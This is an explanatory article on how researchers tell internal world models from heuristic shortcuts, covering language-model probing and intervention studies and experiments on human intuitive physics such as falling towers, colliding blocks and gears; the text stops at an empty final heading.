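# Telling internal world models from heuristic shortcuts in language models

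## What a world model is, and why a heuristic can look the same

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state and how that state changes, which a system uses to produce its answers. The state is everything about the present that matters for what can happen next. In chess, it is roughly the position of the pieces and whose turn it is, and how the pieces got there mostly does not matter. A heuristic, or shortcut, is a rule that maps a cue in the input to an answer without representing the state that makes the answer right.

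*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a well-known shortcut in a neural network that researchers trained to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In their photographs, malignant lesions more often had a ruler beside them, and the network learned to use the ruler as a sign of cancer. It did well on photographs like those it was trained on, and no one could tell from its high score that it was relying on the ruler.

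Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people use a world model or shortcuts to predict how objects move. The same disagreement now exists about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### How language models are trained

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes the steps in between. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists layer by layer, mixing in information from earlier tokens, until the last list yields the prediction. The numbers it computes along the way for a particular text are its activations, which are temporary. The weights are the lasting parameters that determine how each layer transforms the numbers, and training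 adjusts them.

In pretraining, the main phase of training, developers run the network over existing text and repeatedly adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The text often runs to trillions of tokens, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is further training, done afterwards on a smaller and more specific set of examples, for instance to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

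Pretraining rewards only good predictions of text, so, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, it puts no direct pressure on the network to represent the world. A network might still learn to do so, because representing the state of the world helps it predict what people will write, or it might rely on cues in the text instead.

### The idea of a small-scale model

In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting, and so react more safely. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the present use of "world model" to this passage. Five years later, as van Duijn and colleagues recall, the psychologist Edward Tolman reported behaviour that fits the idea. Rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts through it that they had never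 walked.

AI researchers have since used the phrase in several senses. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, note that no definition is generally accepted, and use the term for representations that track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. Mitchell describes a scale of models from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as the example. The weakest is a lookup table of stored answers. Next is a map, which can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth would orbit if the Sun were five percent heavier. A world model in the sense used here has to include change, so the orrery is roughly the weakest model that qualifies.

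### A walker on three squares

A very small world shows why we can't tell from good answers alone whether a system has a world model or uses a heuristic. A walker starts at the left end of a line of three squares, numbered 1 to 3. Each move goes one square left (L) or right (R), and moves off the line are illegal. Given the moves so far, a system must list the legal next moves.

The state is a single number, the walker's square. R adds one to it and L subtracts one. Only R is legal from square 1, only L is legal from square 3, and both are legal from square 2. A system that keeps this number up to date will correctly predict which moves are legal after a history of any length.

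Now compare two short histories:

| History | Squares occupied | Last two moves | Is L legal next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 1, 2, 1 | RL | No |
| RRL | 1, 2, 3, 2 | RL | Yes |

A rule that uses only the last two moves must give the same answer in both rows, so it is wrong in one of them. A rule that uses more moves has the same problem. The histories RLRL and RRLRL share their last four moves, yet the walker ends on square 1 after RLRL and on square 2 after RRLRL. Each RL added to both histories makes the shared ending two moves longer and leaves each final square unchanged, so a rule that uses any fixed number of final moves will be wrong for some history.

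How much this matters depends on the training data. Suppose the walkers in the data nearly always cross the whole line before they turn round, as in RRLLRRLL. Then a rule based on the last two moves does very well. It allows only L after RR, only R after LL, and both after RL or LR. It makes one mistake each time a walker turns back on the middle square. A walker is on the middle square at every second step, so if it turns back on one visit in a hundred, the rule gives the right answer 99.5% of the time.

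Walkers who toss a coin on the middle square are harder to track with a short window of moves, but a long window works well for them too. Two equal moves in a row always end on an end square, so any RR or LL inside the window reveals the position. The position stays ambiguous only if the moves alternate perfectly, which happens in one case in 32 for a window of 11 moves and one in 1,024 for a window of 21.

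Testing on walks drawn from the training distribution, meaning the range and relative frequency of cases met in training, will therefore barely distinguish the rule from the model. An examiner will learn much more from two questions about a long alternating walk, one with an extra R in front and one without.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which the shortcut uses no information about the game so far. Players drop disks into an upright grid with seven columns, and may choose any column that is not yet full. The state is the number of disks in each column. The shortcut is a program that always gives every column the same probability, one in seven. It can go wrong only once some column is full, so with 1,000 rows it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of all states. Vafa and colleagues prove that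 a system whose next-move predictions were exactly right in every case would have recovered the rules of the game completely. However, a system whose predictions are very nearly right may still be far from recovering them.

### A definition that looks inside the network

If scores cannot show whether a system has a world model, a definition has to refer to what happens inside the system. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers such a definition. Its motivating example is a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences. The program never errs, yet it seems unhelpful to say it has a model of the game.

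Their scheme has a world W and an observation function α, which turns the world into the network's input X. The network computes its output Y in two stages. A function f₁ takes the input to the internal activations Z, and f₂ takes the activations to the output. The activations contain a world model M if some simple function g, applied to them, gives the same result as a simple description φ of the world itself:

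φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

For the walker, α gives the written moves, φ gives the square, and g must recover that square from the activations. "Simple" often means linear, so that g is a weighted sum of the activations. Without this restriction, almost any function would count, and the definition would rule out almost nothing.

Two more conditions exclude trivial cases. Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute it from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none could compute it from the output. The three-square line meets neither condition, because the walker's square is one plus the number of R's minus the number of L's, a weighted sum of the input, and the list of legal moves also reveals the square. Finding the square in a network's activations would therefore prove very little, which is one reason experimenters use richer domains such as the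 board game Othello. Similarly, statistics of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of the world's geography, so a map in a language model's activations may reflect little of the model's own computation.

The definition deliberately covers only the representation of a state. It leaves the effects of actions on that state to later work, so a network could satisfy it without having a world model that includes change.

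### Represented, used, general

Claims about world models often conflate three questions: whether the system represents the state, whether it uses that representation, and whether it generalises to cases unlike those in training. The answers can differ for the same system.

To find out whether a model represents a state, researchers usually train a probe, a small predictor that reads a given quantity from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in some form. But they may only preserve the list of moves in a game, and as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful probe could then learn the rules and compute the board state itself. Even a state that a very simple probe can read may have no effect on the model's output. Li and colleagues imagine activations with two parts, where one encodes the state and the output depends only on the other.

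Finding out whether a network uses the information therefore requires a separate test, called an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative continuations when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. The neuron affected the tone of the output, though it could not by itself determine the next character.

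A network can have and use a representation that works only in some cases. For example, it might track the walker's square correctly over walks of up to 20 moves, the longest in its training data, but lose track on longer ones. Li and colleagues call a model that works only in part of its domain "local", and suspect that general-purpose systems may not be able to do better. Success on new cases does not prove that a representation exists either, because the program that ignores the disks gives valid moves on countless boards that nobody has played. New cases are informative only when the state and the cue lead to different answers.

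### Mixtures, and the dispute about language models

A system may also combine a partial model with heuristics. It could track the square on short walks and rely on the last few moves on long ones, or do both at once and add the results. Real networks rarely compute anything exactly, so Li and colleagues require only that their equations hold to a good approximation. They take an approximate fit as evidence for a world model "that only partially explains the system's behavior". Mitchell (2025) suggests in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that people may well be mixed cases too.

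OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever holds that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text accurately is learning a compressed model of that world. Quanta Magazine counts Geoffrey Hinton and Chris Olah among those with similar views. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in more detail against the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues use for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. They argue that training to predict words does not rule out representing the world, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. This shows that pretraining could produce a world model, but experiments are needed to find out whether it did.

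Recent results suggest that failure on one task is a poor guide to what training on text can produce. In 2023 Kim and Schuster found that text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed at a task that required tracking objects in boxes. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that far smaller models can track entities in naturalistic stories better than people can.

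Sceptics give different reasons for doubting that language models have world models. Yann LeCun argues that models which generate text token by token lack them in principle, and has proposed a different architecture. Subbarao Kambhampati attributes the models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that brains build models of a changing world from the start and learn quickly because of it, whereas language models begin with pattern prediction and leave the rest to emerge. Part of the evidence is uneven performance. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, but got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. We would expect such unevenness from a collection of heuristics, but also from a system with a good model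 of some domains and a poor one of others, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Mitchell finds no strong evidence yet that large language models have abstract world models, and suggests why they might not need them. People have limited working memory and energy, so they may have to compress what they learn into general models. A network with an enormous number of parameters can store a great many specific rules instead.

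Some defenders believe something close to this. Levinstein told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, that language models hold "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", and that these operate alongside shallower heuristics. Mitchell and Levinstein could both accept that a given model uses both. They disagree about how much of its success the world-model part explains, and the answer may differ between board games, arithmetic and physics.

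## Experiments on people: falling towers and colliding blocks

A ball that rolls out of a curved tube lying flat on a table continues in a straight line, because nothing pushes it sideways any more. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980), in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, found that many people expect it to keep curving. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the ball's path, and many drew a curve. The youngest children did as well as the college students, while school-aged children made more mistakes.

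People who make this error may have a wrong world model, such as one in which a ball that has been moving along a curve tends to keep curving. Or they may have no general model of motion, only different rules of thumb for different situations. Either way, the errors seemed to show that people don't predict motion with a roughly correct model of physics.

The evidence was weaker than it looked. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) point out in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that most participants in the early studies gave the right answer, and that people are often very accurate when they watch or handle moving objects.

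### Towers of blocks

Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people predict everyday events with an "intuitive physics engine". A physics engine is the software that moves objects in a video game. It starts from a description of the scene, including the position, shape and mass of each object, calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats the calculation until the event is over. In mental simulation, a person likewise predicts a physical event by running an internal model of it forward step by step. Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people run a few simulations from slightly different starting points and combine the outcomes, because they see the scene only roughly.

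In the first experiment, 13 people saw 60 towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a seven-point scale whether each tower would fall. The researchers ran an ordinary physics engine on the same towers many times, each time shifting the blocks at random and adding a small random push. The model's prediction for each tower was the average share of blocks that fell. These predictions best matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.92, when the shifts were about a fifth of a block's shorter side and the push was like a light tap. Without the random shifts and pushes, the correlation was 0.64.

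One of the towers stands, but almost any small shift of its blocks would bring it down. The noisy simulation predicted that it would fall, and people rated it among the least stable towers in the set. Someone who reasoned with correct physics but saw the blocks' positions imprecisely would make the same mistake.

The researchers chose the amount of noise to fit these ratings, so the high correlation is not strong evidence by itself. They kept the same noise settings for the next three experiments, so those were a harder test. Because participants saw whether each tower fell after rating it, the researchers also checked whether they had simply learned to recognise unstable towers during the experiment. Ratings did not improve with practice, and a second group who never saw the outcomes gave almost the same ratings as the first.

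### Could simpler features explain the ratings?

Tall towers fall more often than short ones, so a person could do fairly well by looking only at height. Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics*, had compared several such shortcuts with a noisy simulation in an earlier version of the tower task:

| Basis for predicting people's ratings | Correlation with the ratings |
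|---|---|
| Noisy simulation | 0.89 |
| Height of the tower | 0.77 |
| Top-heaviness | 0.43 |
| How far the centre of mass lies to one side | 0.22 |

Height predicted people's ratings well enough to be a serious alternative to the simulation. It was also a confound, meaning that it varied with the feature of interest, so the data could not show which of them drove people's answers. Hamrick and colleagues therefore built a new set of towers that all had the same height, and the simulation still had a correlation of 0.77 with people's ratings.

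Battaglia and colleagues also fitted combinations of features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks. In every experiment, these combinations predicted people's ratings less well than the simulation did, even though the researchers had to fit a new combination each time.

In another version of the experiment, ten people judged which direction a tower would fall. Their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of the towers. A simulation can answer this question as easily as the first, because each run already contains the final position of every block, whereas a rule such as "tall towers fall" doesn't predict a direction.

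The most informative change was to the blocks' masses. The researchers made some blocks ten times as heavy as others, marked the difference by colour, and built pairs of towers with the same shape but different heavy blocks. A rule based on shape alone must give the same answer for both towers in a pair, just as a rule based on the last few moves must give the same answer for two walks with the same ending. People's ratings differed within pairs, and the differences had a correlation of 0.73 with those the simulation predicted. For the direction of the fall, the correlation was 0.50. A simulation that treated all blocks as equally heavy matched the ratings much less well.

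In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table that held red and yellow blocks, and judged whether more red or more yellow blocks would end up on the floor. Some tables had obstacles at the edges. The simulation's correlation with people's judgments was 0.89, and it dropped to 0.68 when the simulation left out the obstacles. In another condition, an arrow showed the direction of the bump. The evidence from this condition is less clear, because a simulation that left out the arrow's direction did almost as well as one that included it (0.82 against 0.86).

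These results make it unlikely that people judge towers by height or by a few features of their shape, but they do not rule out every kind of rule. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that rules could be about as flexible as a simulation if they described physical behaviour in general instead of particular scenarios. Battaglia and colleagues estimate from the variation in people's answers that each judgment rests on only three to seven simulations, and they suggest that people use heuristics when a simulation would take too long or need too much precision.

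### Which of two colliding objects is heavier?

Two colliding objects make a cleaner test than a tower, because a short formula gives the correct answer and we can work out exactly what each theory predicts. A block of mass m₁ slides at velocity u into a stationary block of mass m₂. The blocks separate, and an observer judges which is heavier.

Let r be the mass ratio m₁/m₂, and let e be the elasticity of the collision. Elasticity is close to 1 for billiard balls, which bounce apart with almost no loss of energy, and 0 for balls of wet clay, which do not bounce at all. According to Newtonian mechanics, the velocities after impact are:

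v₁ = u(r − e) / (r + 1)

v₂ = ur(1 + e) / (r + 1)

A negative v₁ means that the first block bounces back.

The observer can find the heavier block without knowing the elasticity. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, has the same total before and after the collision, so m₁u = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂. Rearranging gives m₁(u − v₁) = m₂v₂. If the first block is heavier, v₂ has to be larger than u − v₁ to keep the two sides equal. The moving block is therefore heavier if and only if:

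v₁ + v₂ > u

Suppose the moving block arrives at a speed of 4 and has 0.8 times the mass of the other. The table shows what happens in a perfectly elastic collision and in one where the blocks almost stick together, like clay.

| Elasticity | Moving block afterwards (v₁) | Struck block afterwards (v₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.44 | 3.56 | about 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 1.96 | about 3.5 |

Both sums are below 4, so the rule correctly identifies the struck block as the heavier one.

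Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, argued that people use two heuristics rather than combining the velocities in this way: the object that moves faster after the impact is lighter, and an object that bounces back is lighter. The heuristics conflict in the elastic example. The struck block leaves much faster, so the first heuristic wrongly implies that it is lighter. The moving block bounces back slightly, so the second heuristic correctly implies that the moving block is lighter. Gilden and Proffitt proposed that people go by whichever cue stands out more.

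They tested this with animated discs that could also bounce off at an angle. In the first experiment, 24 students were right 87% of the time when the incoming disc was heavier and 60% of the time when it was lighter. Other trials hid the incoming disc until impact, which made a bounce harder to notice. Accuracy in those trials rose to 94% for heavier incoming discs and fell to 42%, worse than guessing, for lighter ones. This fits the final-speed heuristic, because the struck disc nearly always left faster in these collisions, whichever disc was heavier. In a second experiment, with 12 students, accuracy was 83% when a single cue stood out and pointed the right way, but 62% when both cues stood out and pointed in opposite directions.

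In *Heuristic judgment of mass ratio in two-body collisions*, Gilden and Proffitt (1994) later found strong support for the same heuristics in other researchers' data.

### How a correct model can make the same mistake

When one object strikes another that is at rest, people tend to think the moving object is heavier, even when it is somewhat lighter. Psychologists call this the motor object bias. For years it was a main argument that people use heuristics, since the final-speed heuristic predicts it and Newtonian mechanics does not.

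Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, showed that a correct physical model also predicts the bias if the observer sees velocities imprecisely. In their "noisy Newton" account, people know how masses and velocities constrain each other, but they combine a rough reading of each velocity with their expectation that slow movement is more common than fast movement. The less precise the reading, the more their estimate moves towards what they expected.

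The correct rule compares the initial velocity with the sum of the final velocities. An observer who expects slow movement underestimates both, the initial velocity more than the sum. A very heavy block hardly slows down when it hits a light one, and can send it off at up to twice its own speed. The final velocities can therefore add up to almost three times the initial velocity, so a large sum is less surprising than an equally large initial velocity.

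As a made-up example, suppose that in the elastic case the observer's estimate of the initial velocity shrinks by 30%, from 4 to 2.8, while the estimate of the sum shrinks by 5%, from 3.1 to about 3.0. The estimated sum is now larger than the estimated initial velocity, so an observer who applies the correct rule wrongly concludes that the moving block is heavier.

The same account explains why people do worse when collisions are less elastic, an effect that had also counted against Newtonian theories. The gap between the initial velocity and the sum of the final ones is proportional to 1 + e. In the example, the gap is about 0.9 when the collision is perfectly elastic and 0.5 when the elasticity is 0.1. With a smaller gap, the same perceptual error reverses the comparison more often.

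The bias therefore does not distinguish between the two theories, but Sanborn and colleagues found a case where their predictions differ. When the elasticity is 0.1, the struck block always moves slightly faster than the moving block after the collision, and the moving block does not bounce back unless it is very light. The heuristics then favour the moving block as heavier over a wide range of masses, and they do not predict that people will choose it more often as its relative mass grows. People did choose it more often, as the noisy Newton model predicts.

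### Hiding one object after the impact

In *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects*, Sanborn (2014) made one of the objects disappear at the moment of impact so that the theories would make clearly different predictions.

The final-speed heuristic compares two speeds, so it can't be used when one object is missing. If the missing object is the one that was moving at first, the observer also can't see whether it bounced back. Neither heuristic then applies, so people who rely on these heuristics would have to guess and would be right half the time. A person with a physical model could still use the velocity of the remaining object, which carries some information about the masses.

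Forty-two people judged animated collisions between two squares and received no feedback. For 20 of them, one square disappeared by turning black like the background, while for the other 22, the background changed to the colour of the square. When the moving square disappeared, the first group was right 62% of the time and the second group 68%. When the struck square disappeared, the figures were 65% and 66%.

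The noisy Newton model also predicted that the effect of elasticity on people's choices would depend on which block remained visible. A higher final velocity for either block is evidence that the moving block was heavier. If only the struck block remains visible, its final velocity in the table is 3.56 in the elastic collision and 1.96 in the clay-like one, so people should choose the moving block as heavier more often when the collision is elastic. If only the moving block remains visible, its final velocity is −0.44 in the elastic collision and 1.56 in the clay-like one, so people should choose it more often when the collision is clay-like. Sanborn searched the model's possible settings and found none that reversed these predictions.

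People's choices followed the pattern. With the moving object hidden, the two groups chose it as heavier more often in elastic collisions, by 21 and 27 percentage points. With the struck object hidden, they chose the moving object less often in elastic collisions, by 25 and 29 points. At the mass ratio of 0.8 used in the worked example, participants picked the moving object as heavier about 85% of the time when the collision was elastic and that object was hidden, although it was the lighter one. The correct physical model predicts this large error for an observer with the same information.

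The model did not get everything right. Earlier studies had found a stronger motor object bias in less elastic collisions, but this experiment found no such increase when both objects stayed visible. Neither theory predicted that result.

### What the result leaves open

An important caveat in Sanborn's paper is that a logistic regression also reproduces all the main effects. The regression multiplies each visible velocity by a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. The best weights were −0.10 for the initial velocity, 0.85 for the moving object's final velocity and 0.78 for the struck object's, with a constant of −1.0. For the elastic example, with speeds in centimetres per second, this formula gives a 73% chance of wrongly choosing the moving block, a bias produced by the small weight on the initial velocity.

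The regression is a heuristic because it computes an answer from the visible velocities without representing the masses. Sanborn objects that nobody has explained why people would have learned these particular weights. People who learned from correct feedback should end up giving all three velocities weights of the same size. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how people could have acquired the rule, and the rule still fits their choices well. A third model, which compares each new collision with 50 remembered ones, fits them too. The experiment therefore counts strongly against Gilden and Proffitt's two heuristics, but much less against shortcuts in general.

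Memory is a less plausible explanation for people's judgments about towers. Smith, Hamrick and colleagues accept in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that stored examples could explain judgments about two colliding objects. But ten blocks can form so many towers that people will rarely have seen one similar to the one in front of them.

Better evidence that people represent mass comes from a task that required them to use it for something else. In *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects’ masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*, Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020) had people slide simulated pucks towards a target by holding down a button. The correct holding time is proportional to the puck's mass and to the square root of the distance. Participants first practised with two pucks and saw where they stopped. They then used a new puck, but the screen went dark each time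 they released it. Finally, they watched 24 collisions between the new puck and the familiar ones, and tried the new puck again, still without seeing where it went.

After the collisions, participants adjusted their button presses to fit the new puck's relative mass. They could not have worked out how long to press from a rule that only turns velocities into the answer "left" or "right". They might have combined a rough sense of relative weight with the rule "press longer for heavier pucks", so the result does not show that they worked through Newton's equations. It does suggest that they estimated mass in one task and used that estimate in another, as we would expect if mass is part of their model of the scene.

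### Objections to a physics engine in the head

The best-known critics of simulation theories are the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus. In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), they and their colleagues accept that people sometimes use something like simulation, but argue that it is at most a small part of how people reason about physical events, because the theory is both too weak and too strong.

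Simulation is too weak because people easily draw conclusions that a simulation could reach only with great difficulty, or not at all. If you put an eel in a closed tank, you know it will still be there later. A simulation would need a model of how eels swim, and would have to run through many possible movements to confirm that none of them leads outside. A person can use the rule that things in a closed container stay there. Simulation also needs a complete description of the starting situation, while people often reason well without one.

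The theory is too strong because a correct physics engine should not make many of the mistakes that people make. For example, a wheel with most of its mass at the rim rolls down a slope more slowly than a solid one, but many people believe that the distribution of mass makes no difference. Gilden and Proffitt report that even bicycle racers and physics professors have trouble with such problems. Davis and colleagues also cite errors about balance beams, pendulums and probabilities. They grant that perceptual noise can explain the errors in judging colliding masses, but say that nobody has offered such an explanation for most other errors.

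They add that researchers tend to test simulation theories on problems that suit physics engines, such as rigid blocks and bouncing balls, and neglect things like cutting food or tying knots. A theory that succeeds on selected problems may not describe physical reasoning in general.

Supporters of simulation have answered some of these objections. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* extends the approach to liquids, so the theory no longer covers only solid objects. But existing software can also simulate liquids, and the extension does little to address the eel example.

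Smith and colleagues reply to the argument from errors that studies that find large errors typically use abstract diagrams or ask people to explain physical principles. These tasks may engage a separate, more rule-based system, while people use simulation to predict what will happen in realistic scenes. They cite brain-imaging studies in which explicit reasoning about physical concepts activated a wider range of brain areas than perceptual tasks did.

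This is a plausible account of the curved tube, where people typically drew a path on paper. But when a theory has two systems, its proponents can attribute every success to one and every failure to the other. Davis and Marcus (2014), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, had already objected that the noisy Newton theory makes no general, testable predictions until someone specifies which problems it applies to. The distinction between diagrams and realistic scenes begins to specify this, but it doesn't predict what people will do with a realistic scene that would be very hard to simulate.

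Davis and Marcus also criticised the newer studies for relying almost entirely on people's answers. A physics engine and a formula can yield the same prediction for a swinging weight, so answers alone cannot show which one a person uses. Earlier researchers had also measured how long people took and where they looked, which can differ even when the answers are identical.

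## Experiments on people: timing, consistency and mixed strategies

Suppose two interlocking gears differ in size, and a knob on the rim of one fits a groove on the rim of the other. If both gears turn inward, will the knob meet the groove? A person could imagine the gears turning until the knob and groove reach the point of contact. Or the person could compare how far the knob and the groove each are from that point, measured along the rims. Interlocking gears move equal lengths of rim past the point of contact, so the knob and groove will meet if the two distances are equal. Both methods give the right answer, so accuracy cannot show which one a person uses.

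Response times are more informative. Suppose the knob is on a gear with a 3 cm radius, 60 degrees from the point of contact, and the groove is on a gear with a 2 cm radius, 90 degrees from it. The length of rim from each to the point of contact is proportional to the radius times the angle, which is 180 for both gears, so the knob meets the groove. Doubling both angles makes the lengths no harder to compare, but a person who imagines the movement has to imagine twice as much turning. Response times should therefore grow with the angle if people simulate the gears, and stay roughly flat if they compare lengths.

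Schwartz and Black ran this test in *Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning* (1996) and found that response times rose linearly with the angle. Hegarty notes in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* that participants did not know what pattern to expect, so they were not just acting out a theory of how imagination works. People without training showed the same pattern as people who had practised imagining the rotation, which suggests that untrained people imagine it too.

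They do not always do so. Participants could switch to comparing lengths when told to, and those who saw a schematic drawing of the gears tended to compare angles or diameters. A straight line is not conclusive by itself, because tracing a longer stretch of rim by eye would also take more time. But even Davis and colleagues accept that the data largely fit the prediction for both strategies.

Timing can also show what kind of simulation people run. When someone pulls the rope of a pulley system, all the pulleys turn at once, and a physics engine would simulate them all together. Hegarty found that people worked out how the upper pulley turns fastest, then the middle one, then the lower one. When the question was about the middle pulley, they looked at it and at the parts between it and the pulled end of the rope, but not at parts further along. They seem to have followed the movement from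 one part to the next, without picturing the whole system in motion.

People may also change methods during an experiment. When Schwartz and Black asked people about rows of interlocking gears, the participants at first imagined each gear turning. Then they noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and used that rule instead. An average over the whole session would hide the change.

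### The same problem in a different format

If someone cuts a pendulum's string at the end of its swing, the weight is momentarily still and drops straight down. At the lowest point, the weight is moving sideways, so it falls in a curve. Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Edward Vul asked people to draw these paths. According to Davis and colleagues, people did very badly, often getting even the general shape wrong. They were much more accurate when they placed a bucket to catch the weight or positioned the blade that cut the string.

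A problem with two glasses produces an even sharper contrast. A narrow glass and a wide glass are equally tall and hold water up to the same level. Which one has to tilt further before it pours? If the water is a distance d below the rim and the glass has width w, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ where:

tan θ = 2d / w

This holds as long as the water covers the bottom. With the water 2 cm below the rim, a glass 4 cm wide pours at 45 degrees and one 8 cm wide at about 27 degrees, so the narrow glass has to tilt further. Davis and colleagues report that 19 of 20 people got this wrong when they answered without visualising the glasses. According to Hegarty, people who closed their eyes and tilted a real or imaginary empty glass were almost always right, and their answers in the two conditions had no systematic relationship. People also tilted the glass further when they imagined it held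 molasses, which flows more slowly.

Davis and colleagues see such differences as evidence that people have different mechanisms for different tasks, not one correct theory of physics. The results fit equally well with a two-system account, in which people have a physical model but don't use it when they draw or explain. On either view, a wrong answer in one format is weak evidence that a person has no model.

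### Lost blocks and reversed events

In *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019) tested whether people's predictions are consistent. They argued that anyone who predicts events by running noisy simulations must keep track of every interacting object, move them all forward in time together, and give probabilities that are consistent with each other.

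One experiment tested whether people keep track of objects by showing 100 people a standing tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed towers. Only one picture could be the result of that tower falling. The others had an extra block, up to three missing blocks, or blocks of the wrong colour or size. On average, people got 6.33 of 14 problems right, while guessing would give 3.5. They chose correctly 69% of the time when the wrong pictures lacked three blocks, but only about 33% of the time when the wrong pictures had one extra block.

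This is weaker evidence against simulation than it seems. The standing tower stayed on the screen, so people failed even though they could have solved many of the problems by counting blocks. Perhaps they made little effort, or had trouble telling the blocks apart in a heap. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues also acknowledge that a mental simulation might include every block without making such details available for other judgments.

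In the second experiment, 60 people watched two-second clips in which, for example, a red ball and a blue ball rolled down separate series of ramps. They predicted which would reach the ground first. The researchers designed the scenes so that the wrong object looked likely to win when the clip stopped, for instance because it was moving faster or had gone further. On average, people were right on 4.77 of 12 scenes, fewer than the six they would get by guessing.

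Random errors in a simulation would pull the score towards six, not below it. People therefore probably relied on a misleading cue, such as which ball was ahead, although the collision studies show that a correct model with imprecise input can also produce systematic errors. Choosing misleading scenes was reasonable, but the result does not show how often people rely on such cues in ordinary scenes.

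### When two events seem likelier than one

The third experiment examined the conjunction error, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Sixty people watched a clip of a cannonball flying towards a falling pink sphere, above a patch of grass with a hole in it. The clip stopped before the two could meet. People estimated in one trial how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and in another how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

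Someone who runs ten simulations and counts the outcomes cannot make this error, because every run with both a hit and a landing on the grass is also a run with a landing on the grass. Yet people rated the two events together as more likely than the landing alone, by 7.29 percentage points on average, and 62% of them made the error on more than half of the scenes. Those who said they had used simulation made larger errors than the others. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* later found the error in some other physical tasks but not all.

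In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that people make this error but explain it with simulation. A question about the sphere does not mention the cannonball, so people may sometimes leave the cannonball out of their simulation. They have to include it when the question is about a hit.

Let h be the probability of a hit, a the probability that the sphere lands on the grass after a hit, and b the probability that it does so without one. Let s be the probability that people simulate the cannonball when the question does not mention it. The average answers should then be:

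P(grass) = s[ha + (1 − h)b] + (1 − s)b

P(hit and grass) = ha

As a made-up example, suppose the sphere starts above the hole, with h = 0.8, a = 0.7 and b = 0.05. If everyone simulates both objects, P(grass) is 0.57 and P(hit and grass) is 0.56, so there is no error. If people leave out the cannonball 13% of the time, P(grass) falls to 0.50, and "hit and grass" seems likelier than "grass" alone. If the sphere starts above the grass, b might be 0.95. With the same rate of omission, P(grass) is about 0.78, far above 0.56, and the error should not occur.

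Bass and colleagues tested this with 60 new participants and 15 scenes that varied the sphere's starting position and the cannonball's aim. The participants also estimated h, a and b for each scene, so s was the only number left to fit. Across all scenes, people rated the two events together as 5.9 points less likely than the landing alone. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated them as 9.0 points more likely. The best value of s was 0.87, at which the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the differences in people's ratings.

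This is a good result for a model with one adjustable number, because it explains why the error appears in some scenes and not in others. However, people also made the error at some starting positions where the model predicted almost no errors. The model also doesn't predict which objects people will ignore in a new kind of scene. It is hard to see how it would explain the reversed events in the second experiment, because those questions named both objects.

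A person who leaves out the cannonball still has a world model of a simpler scene. Conjunction errors are therefore evidence against the idea that people run the same complete simulation for every question, but they do not show that people use heuristics instead.

### Problems that separate one rule from another

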